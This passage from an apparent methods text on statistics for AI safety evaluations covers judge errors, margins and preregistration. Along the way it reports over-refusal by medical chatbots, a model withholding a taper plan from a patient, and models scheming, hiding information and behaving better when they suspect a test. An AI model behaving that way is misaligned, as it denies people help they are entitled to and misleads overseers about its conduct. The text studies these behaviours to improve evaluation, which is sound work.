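The attack success rate can be an invalid measure of harm if some of the test requests are harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful requests and found questions such as how paid subscriptions to adult websites work. They judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, be borderline in seven and be clearly allowed in two. An intervention that makes a model refuse harmless requests lowers the attack success rate but prevents no harm, so the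 evaluator would count over-refusal, a side effect, as a benefit.

The judge can also make a comparison invalid, even if it is equally accurate in both arms. In another of their examples, two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and a judge classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly. But it tends to miss harmful answers from one system and flag harmless answers from the other, so the measured rates of harmful answers are 46% and 60%.

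### Correcting for the judge's errors

Let a be the true share of harmful answers. Let t be the judge's true-positive rate, the share of harmful answers it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless answers it flags. On average the judge reports

measured rate = t × a + f × (1 − a)

and solving for a gives the correction:

a = (measured rate − f) / (t − f)

Suppose extra training teaches the company's model to begin every answer with a warning but leaves it as harmful as before. The judge now misclassifies many harmful answers as refusals.

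| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful answers | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful answers the judge flags (t) | 90% | 40% |
| Harmless answers the judge flags (f) | 2% | 1% |
| Measured rate | 10.8% | 4.9% |

With 2,000 prompts per arm, the measured drop is 5.9 points, with a standard error of 0.85. The one-sided lower limit is 4.5 points, so the training passes the test for a minimum effect of 3 points (p = 0.0003), even though it had no effect. More prompts would only make this false result look more certain.

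The correction gives (10.8 − 2) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 10% before training and (4.9 − 1) / (0.40 − 0.01) = 10% after it, so the cut disappears. But the company must estimate t and f separately for each arm, by having experts label a sample of answers from both. If it estimated t and f only before training and used those values for both arms, it would get a rate of 3.3% after training and a cut of 6.7 points, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected figure.

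The correction also adds uncertainty, because t and f are themselves estimates. If the experts labelled 100 harmful and 500 harmless answers in each arm, the 95% interval for the corrected cut would run from about −4.5 to 4.5 points. The uncorrected interval extends 1.7 points either side of its estimate. After the correction, the company could neither claim a 3-point cut nor rule one out.

### A prompt that made chatbots more cautious

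*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a case in which the measured safety gain depended on the judge. A prompt cut unsafe overconfidence in medical answers by 24.7 percentage points when scored by one AI judge and by 13.1 points when scored by another. The prompt also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

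In the original study, *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, the physician Koyar Afrasyab (2026) gave four models 300 medical questions each, many with important details missing. Each model answered them once with a standard prompt and once with a prompt that told it to list the evidence it had and lacked, decide whether this was enough, and avoid a definite diagnosis or treatment if it wasn't. An answer counted as unsafely overconfident if the model committed to a conclusion without enough information.

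The main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, rated 49.3% of answers unsafe with the standard prompt and 24.7% with the cautious one. Claude Sonnet 5 then scored the same answers. Of all 3,534 answers that both judges scored, 1,147 were unsafe according to GPT-5.4-nano but safe according to Sonnet, and only 15 were the other way around. The drop was large enough to pass a 3-point margin with either judge, but with a 15-point margin the verdict would depend on the judge.

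Afrasyab also had physicians label answers without telling them which model or prompt had produced each one. In a sample chosen to include a higher share of dangerous answers than usual, GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six answers that most of the physicians called unsafe, but also 27 of the 60 that most called safe, a false-positive rate of 45%.

Applying the correction with these error rates gives a true unsafe rate of about 8% with the standard prompt and an impossible −37% with the cautious one. A judge that wrongly flags 45% of safe answers can't produce an unsafe rate of only 24.7%, so its false-positive rate with the cautious prompt must have been lower. If the 45% rate applied to the standard prompt, the true reduction was at most 8 points, and most of the measured reduction came from fewer false positives. But the sample was small and deliberately unusual, and Afrasyab warns against applying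 its figures to the whole study.

There is also good evidence that the models' behaviour really changed. The judge might have rewarded the headings that the cautious prompt added to each answer, so Afrasyab tested the same headings with other instructions on a subset of the questions. The unsafe rate was 22.9% with the cautious instruction, 37.7% with a neutral one and 79.8% with an instruction to commit to a definite answer. The headings alone can't explain such large differences. Abou Mrad and colleagues leave out this experiment, so readers of their summary would probably underestimate the evidence for a real effect.

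But some of that effect came from models refusing to diagnose. The main measure counts a refusal as safe, even when the question contains everything needed for a diagnosis. On 330 such questions, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%, and refusals rose from 12.7% to 46.4%.

| Model | Cut in unsafe answers, main judge (points) | Fall in correct diagnoses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43.0 | 7 |
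| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.0 | 58 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3 | 2 |
| Grok 4.3 | 6.3 | 10 |

Over-refusal explains little of the gain for GPT-5.5 but most of it for Gemini, which went from declining 18% of the answerable questions to declining 82%. An evaluator who looked only at the safety measure would rank Gemini second. A single AI judge scored the diagnoses, and no physician has checked these figures.

A fall in correct answers can mean that the model no longer knows something or that it won't say it. Evaluators can tell these apart by changing who asks. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) gave six models sixty clinical scenarios. One heavily safety-trained model would explain to a physician how to taper off a sedative but withhold the full plan from the patient who needed it, although the clinical facts were identical, so the model still had the knowledge. The difference matters for a dangerous capability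 because an attacker may be able to talk a model out of refusing, which wouldn't help if the model lacked the knowledge.

### Training that resembles the test

Training can also lower the harmful-answer rate on a test without lowering it much elsewhere. Evaluators usually check for this by testing on new items from a different source. For example, Chen and colleagues' best method for reducing deception did much worse in the Petri audit than on the tests used to develop it.

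New test items may not be enough if the training data describe how safety tests work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on synthetic documents about the design of evaluations. The models then scored as safer on safety benchmarks, and their outputs never mentioned recognizing a test. An evaluator who suspects this effect can train a comparison model similarly but without such documents. If the two models score differently, the documents are part of the explanation.

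### A model that knows it is being tested

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published a study of training models not to scheme, or secretly pursue their own aims. The trained models took fewer covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the people they worked for. But they sometimes reasoned explicitly about whether they were being tested, so they might have behaved well only because they thought they were being watched.

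The researchers examined this with counterfactual tests, which change what a model's reasoning says about being tested while keeping the task the same, then compare the rates of covert actions. According to Heidari and colleagues, reasoning about being tested reduced covert actions. Part of the measured improvement may therefore come from the models' awareness of the test and would not carry over to ordinary use. The study also found that models mentioned being tested much more often after reinforcement learning aimed only at capability. A before-and-after comparison can therefore mislead even if the training in between was unrelated to safety.

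For example, suppose a model acts covertly in 2% of runs when it suspects a test and in 12% when it doesn't, and training changes neither rate. If the share of runs in which it suspects a test rises from 20% to 60%, the overall rate falls from 10% to 6%. This 4-point drop exceeds the company's margin, but the rate is still 12% with real users who don't make the model suspect a test.

In this example, comparing only the runs without suspicion correctly shows no change, with a rate of 12% both before and after training. But training may change which tasks make the model suspicious, and then the two groups of runs contain different tasks. Evaluators can avoid this problem by changing the model's reasoning on one fixed set of tasks.

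Later studies disagree about how much test recognition matters. Heidari and colleagues cite Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that stating awareness of a test had little effect on the behaviour of open-weight reasoning models, and Aranguri and Bloom, who found that it raised the refusal rate of one such model, Kimi K2.5, on a safety benchmark. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that recognition could also make a model look worse than it is, if the model misbehaves because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences. Because the results are mixed, an evaluator can't apply a correction from another study and has to measure the effect in the model being tested.

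Counting how often a model mentions a test is an unreliable way to tell whether it recognizes one. Heidari and colleagues studied six open-weight models and found that, in all six, a simple statistical readout of the model's internal activity could distinguish test prompts from real conversations better than chance. But an AI judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and the internal signal hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. The test prompts also differed from the conversations in subject and style, so the readout may have picked up those differences instead.

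The rate of mentions also depends on how answers are scored. The judge scored 3% to 6% of answers from the fully trained Olmo 3 models above zero when it used a scale from 0 to 3, but well over half when it used a scale from 0 to 100.

A more direct check is to suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. If a drop in harm remains when this adjustment is made in both arms, test recognition is a much less likely explanation. The method requires access to the model's internals, which outside evaluators often lack. One outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of a recent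 Anthropic model because the model so often said it was being tested.

### From the measured drop to the harm

The company's 3-point margin refers to harmful answers that users receive. The test measures a judge's verdicts on a set of test prompts, which is a proxy for that harm. Suppose expert labels and tests that resemble ordinary use suggest that only 60% of a measured cut is real and carries over to users. The company should then require a measured cut of more than 5 points, because 60% of 5 is 3. If the share could be anywhere from 30% to 90%, a cautious company would plan for 30% and require 10 points.

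The share may also fall over time. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that when a team keeps whichever version a judge scores highest, it selects for errors that the judge overlooks. The judge's scores can then keep improving while the outcome that matters stays the same or gets worse. They recommend comparing the chosen version with the one it would replace on cases kept out of development, using assessors who did not help build the judge or choose the version.

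If nobody has checked how the judge's verdicts relate to the harm, a result that clears the 3-point margin shows only that the judge flagged fewer answers to those prompts.

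## Fixing the rules in advance and judging a finished report

The company fixed its 3-point margin before it tested the filter. Suppose it had instead waited for result (e), a cut of 4 points with a one-sided lower limit of 2.0, and then decided that 2 points was enough. The claim that the cut exceeds 2 points would still be sound, because the lower limit lies above the true cut in at most 5% of tests, whatever margin the company chooses later. But the company's only reason for calling 2 points enough would be that the filter had achieved it.

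If a company chooses its margin after seeing the data, and always picks the largest one the data support, it will accept every filter with a significant benefit. With 20,000 prompts per arm, a filter that truly cuts harmful answers by 1 point would pass about 96% of the time, whereas it would almost never pass if the margin were fixed at 3 points. For side effects, choosing the margin after seeing the data means that no filter can fail, because every result fits inside some margin.

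### A margin that a reviewer proposed

In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activity of language models to make harmful tool calls more or less frequent. A tool call is a model's request to use outside software, for example to filter job applicants. The researchers used examples of bad behaviour to work out which alteration to make. They compared the effects of taking these examples from the original model and from a compressed copy of it.

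None of the planned comparisons in the study by Bonás and colleagues showed a significant difference, and they rightly concluded that they had shown neither a difference nor equivalence. A reviewer then suggested an equivalence margin of 7 percentage points in either direction, and all five comparisons passed. Bonás and colleagues label this analysis exploratory and write that the margin was "neither prespecified nor independently established as practically negligible".

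The label matters because the verdict depends on the margin. Of the five intervals, the one for Llama-3.1-8B extends furthest from zero, running from −5.47 to 1.75 points. Four comparisons would pass with a margin of 5 points, three with 4 points, and only one with 3 points. The planned analysis used a stricter correction for multiple comparisons, and its interval for Llama, from −7.01 to 3.15, extends just past even the 7-point margin.

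Seven points is also a wide margin for some of these models. In Ministral-3-8B, the whole effect of the alteration was about 6 points, so a version of the alteration that had no effect would still fall within the margin of the original.

A margin set in advance can still be a poor one. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) describes a test of memory in robot-control models for which the researchers set a 7.5-point margin before launch. They chose it because a power simulation showed that it was feasible, so it reflected their budget rather than the smallest difference that would matter. They also assumed in the simulation that a sham intervention would change the outcome in 5% of cases, but the actual rate was 12% to 14.5%. When they reran the simulation at about the actual rate, the test found equivalence 91% of the time if there was no true difference and 29% of the time if the true difference was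 5 points.

### What to register

Preregistration means depositing a dated plan, before collecting data, in a place where the evaluator can't quietly change it. For the company's filter, the plan could look like this:

| Item | The company's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The filter cuts harmful answers by more than 3 points and raises wrong refusals by less than 0.5 points |
| Baseline | The current chatbot, with its existing safeguards on |
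| Outcome | The share of hostile prompts that get a harmful answer, and the share of harmless requests refused |
| Scorer | One named AI judge and version, with experts labelling a sample from both arms |
| Margins and reasons | The calculation of costs and benefits behind each margin |
| Sample size | 900 hostile prompts and 10,000 harmless requests per arm |
| Stopping rule | No analysis until the judge has scored every answer |
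| Decisions | Buy if both claims pass; reject if the data rule out a 3-point cut or show that refusals rose by more than 0.5 points; otherwise run one larger test on new prompts |

Each entry fixes a choice that the evaluator could otherwise make after seeing the results. The choice of scorer is easy to overlook. When Bonás and colleagues had three AI judges score the same answers from Llama-3.1-70B, the measured cut in harmful tool calls was 12 points with Grok 4.5, 35 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 39 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With a 20-point margin, an evaluator who had not named a judge in advance could get either verdict by choosing among the three afterwards.

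The stopping rule matters for a similar reason. If an evaluator tests for a difference after each fifth of the data and stops at the first p-value below 0.05, an intervention with no effect will produce a statistically significant result about 14% of the time instead of 5%. An evaluator who wants to stop early should register a sequential test.

The plan should also say what it would mean for the study to miss its criterion. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) tested whether Claude Opus 5 accepts a false claim more often when the claim comes from a software tool. In one study, the model accepted the claim in all 60 trials with plain text and in 57 of 60 with a tool result. Acceptance with plain text was already at 100%, so a tool result could not have raised it, and the study missed its registered criterion (p = 1). The paper correctly adds that this is not evidence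 of equivalence. A small pilot might have revealed the problem, and listing "inconclusive" as a possible result in the plan would have told readers in advance how to interpret such an outcome.

### One success among many, or success everywhere

Suppose the company tests its filter on ten categories of harm, such as fraud and self-harm, with a 3-point margin and a 5% error rate in each. If passing in any one category counts as success, the company needs to correct for multiple testing. A filter that cuts harm by exactly 3 points in every category doesn't exceed the margin in any of them, but without a correction it would pass at least one test about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

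Bonferroni's correction lowers the error rate in each category to 0.5%, which makes each test harder to pass. If a filter truly cuts harmful answers from 10% to 4%, the company would need about 1,670 prompts per arm in each category for 80% power, instead of 880.

If every category must pass, the company needs no correction for multiple testing, as with any joint claim, but good filters will often fail. With 880 prompts per arm in each category, a filter that cuts the rate from 10% to 4% everywhere has an 80% chance of passing each test, but only an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of passing all ten. To raise the chance of passing all ten to 80%, each test needs about 98% power, which takes about 1,910 prompts per arm in each category.

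These figures apply when results in different categories are independent. If the results tend to rise and fall together, the 40% risk is lower and the 11% chance is higher.

*PRISM* contains both kinds of claim. In Ministral-3-8B, the alteration based on the compressed copy cut harmful tool calls by 5.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 10.1. After correction for 18 comparisons, the interval runs from 0.0 to 11.6 and no longer excludes zero. *PRISM* also corrects its five equivalence tests, which is necessary only for claiming equivalence in individual comparisons. Uncorrected 90% intervals would have been enough for the single claim that all five were equivalent.

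### What existing guidance asks for

Drug trials have had such rules for decades. ICH E9, a 1998 guideline that drug regulators in many countries follow, tells researchers to name a primary outcome in the protocol and to justify the size of effect the trial aims to detect. The protocol must also state any equivalence or non-inferiority margin, which is the largest difference that is clinically acceptable. The guideline warns against concluding equivalence from a non-significant test of no difference. Its advice on multiplicity matches the approach described above. Researchers who must show an effect on every primary outcome need no correction, but they should consider the loss of power.

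The closest equivalent for AI is *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for trials in which people work with or without an AI system. Under these guidelines, researchers register a protocol, one primary outcome, a threshold for practical significance and stopping rules. They state in the abstract whether the trial tests for superiority, non-inferiority or equivalence, and they consider an equivalence test when they expect little or no effect.

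Two of the guidelines' recommendations need care. They suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when researchers have no better information, although they elsewhere advise against using such conventions without justification. They also set the significance threshold for new causal claims at 0.005, which guards against false claims of benefit but requires about 70% more participants for the same power. But in a trial of whether AI helps people make weapons, the developer hopes for a non-significant result, and the stricter threshold makes that result easier to get. A trial with 80% power at the 5% level has only about 50% power at 0.5%. Such a trial should take "the uplift is dangerous" as its null hypothesis, so that a stricter threshold makes it harder to conclude that the uplift is not dangerous.

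The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has drafted best practices for automated tests, AI 800-2. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* dates the initial public draft to 30 January 2026, with comments invited until 31 March. This still appears to be the current version, since a best-practice document published in July by NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, links to it. The draft's first practice is to define clear objectives, which would be a natural place to state a margin. It also covers choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to *NIST benchmark reliability*, a comment from Princeton researchers, the draft concentrates on measuring what models can do, although many of its practices also apply to other behaviour. A companion document, AI 800-3, offers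 statistical models that NIST says often measure the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely than current methods. NAAIMES excludes both safeguard testing and the interpretation of results from its own document.

Kaur proposes a template of 22 fields for reporting a red-team test that found no harm. An evaluator fills in the exact number of trials and harmful answers, what counts as one trial, the dependence between related prompts, and a minimum detectable effect chosen in advance. The template also has fields for the loss from a wrong release and the starting odds that the model is unsafe. It has no field for a comparison arm or side effects, so an evaluator of an intervention would have to add both, along with a margin for each.

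Developers currently publish much less than this. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about frontier models, Kaur found only one harm rate with an exact numerator and denominator, presumably the four cases in 328 prompts from Claude 2's model card. None of the nine reported how strongly results from related prompts depend on one another. Kaur plans to publish the full review separately, so the count may change, but a reader with only a percentage can't tell whether it came from 50 prompts or 50,000.

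### How to read a report that states no smallest effect

Suppose a developer announces that new training "significantly reduced deceptive answers by 38%", from 8% to 5% on 1,000 test prompts per arm (p = 0.007). The developer adds that refusals of harmless requests, which rose from 3.0% to 4.6%, "did not significantly increase" (p = 0.19). The developer does not give the sample size for the refusals or state the smallest effect that would matter for either outcome.

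The reader first recovers the counts. Deceptive answers fell from 80 to 50. For the refusals, a two-sided p-value of 0.19 means the 1.6-point rise is about 1.31 standard errors, so one standard error is about 1.22 points. With an average rate of 3.8%, this implies 2 × 0.038 × 0.962 / 0.0122², or roughly 490 requests per arm. Given the rounding, the figures fit a rise from 15 to 23 refusals out of about 500 requests per arm.

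The next step is to check the intervals. Deceptive answers fell by 3.0 points (95% interval 0.8 to 5.2), and refusals rose by 1.6 points (95% interval −0.8 to 4.0). The developer tested the side effect on half as many requests as the benefit, and the interval for refusals includes a rise to more than double their previous level.

The reader then needs margins and reasons for them. Suppose the reader runs a customer-service chatbot that handles 100,000 requests a month, and staff can handle at most 1,000 additional wrong refusals a month, so the margin for refusals is 1 percentage point. Suppose 5% of requests can elicit deception, and the reader considers one deceptive answer as bad as 20 wrong refusals. The training then has to cut the rate of deceptive answers to those requests by 0.01 / (20 × 0.05), or 1 point, to make up for a 1-point rise in refusals, according to the break-even formula.

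| Claim | Evidence | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers fell on these prompts | 95% interval from 0.8 to 5.2 points | Yes |
| They fell by more than 1 point | One-sided lower limit of 1.2 points | Yes, narrowly |
| They fell by 38% | 95% interval from 12% to 56% | Only as a best estimate |
| Refusals did not rise | 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.0 points | No |
| Refusals rose by less than 1 point | One-sided upper limit of 3.6 points | No |

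With these weights, a 1-point rise in refusals cancels a 1-point cut in deception, so the net benefit is 3.0 − 1.6 = 1.4 points. Its 95% interval runs from −1.8 to 4.6, so the training could leave the reader worse off. The reader can ask the developer for a larger test of refusals. About 3,600 harmless requests per arm would give 80% power to show that the rise is below 1 point if the training causes no rise at all, but the developer would need about 15,600 per arm if the true rise is half a point.

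The claims that survive could still fail for two reasons. If the developer measured twelve behaviours and announced only the one that improved, Bonferroni's correction raises the p-value from 0.007 to about 0.08. If the 1,000 prompts came from 100 templates, with a correlation of 0.1 between prompts from the same template, the interval for the cut would run from almost zero to 6 points, and the claim of a cut of more than 1 point would fail.

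This reader chose the margins after the developer had published the results, which seems to break the rule about choosing in advance. The danger is smaller because the margins come from the reader's own costs and the reader gains nothing from a pass, but it is still wise to write them down before calculating the intervals. The reader can also solve for the tightest margin the data support, as Ferrara did. *Regression-Based Proximal Reconciliation of Conflicting Trials with Unmeasured Effect Modifiers* (2026) calls this margin the "least equivalent allowable difference", and *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) finds it by taking the end of the 90% interval further from zero. For the refusals, that interval runs from −0.4 to 3.6, so only someone who would tolerate a change of more than 3.6 points can call the side effect negligible.

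### Speed and lenient margins

Registration might slow research in a field where new models quickly replace old ones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that AI changes faster than traditional experiments and that some teams will find its full list of guidelines demanding. It proposes ready-made templates and power calculators rather than a reduced list, arguing that strength in one area doesn't make up for a gap in another.

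The delay is a drawback for trials with people, which are slow to arrange. But the plan for an automated test like the company's fits on a page, and the company can reuse most of it for the next version of the filter. Exploratory work needs no plan as long as the researchers label it as exploratory, as Bonás and colleagues did. If the model changes halfway through, the evaluator can amend the plan and record the date and reason. A company under attack can install a filter at once and register the test it will use to decide whether to keep the filter.

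Publishing a plan could also reveal the test prompts to people who want to train on them or defeat them. The evaluator can avoid this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the prompts instead, a short code that doesn't reveal the file's contents but will no longer match if anyone changes the file.

A more serious objection is that developers could register lenient margins. A developer that allows itself 10 points of extra refusals will pass without cheating, but the result won't show anything useful. Registration can't prevent this, but it lets other people see and challenge the margin and its justification, as the US drug regulator's advisers did with the ximelagatran trials.

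Some justifications for a margin will be inadequate. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) defends a 2-point margin for an AI model partly by noting that three large clinical trials used margins of 3.5, 8 and 12 points. Those margins reflect the consequences of particular diseases and treatments, so they cannot show that 2 points is strict enough for a different kind of error.

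A lenient margin is easier to spot when a report also gives the result at a stricter one. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) tested whether the error rate of a hiring system changes how much applicants value five features, such as a right of appeal. Four of the five met the registered margin of 0.05, but only two of those met a margin of 0.03. The other two missed it by less than 0.003, which the result at 0.05 alone would not show.

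A customer or regulator who will bear the consequences can also set the margin before the developer runs the test. A developer could still register several plans and publish only the one that succeeded, so the registry has to list every plan, including those without a published result.
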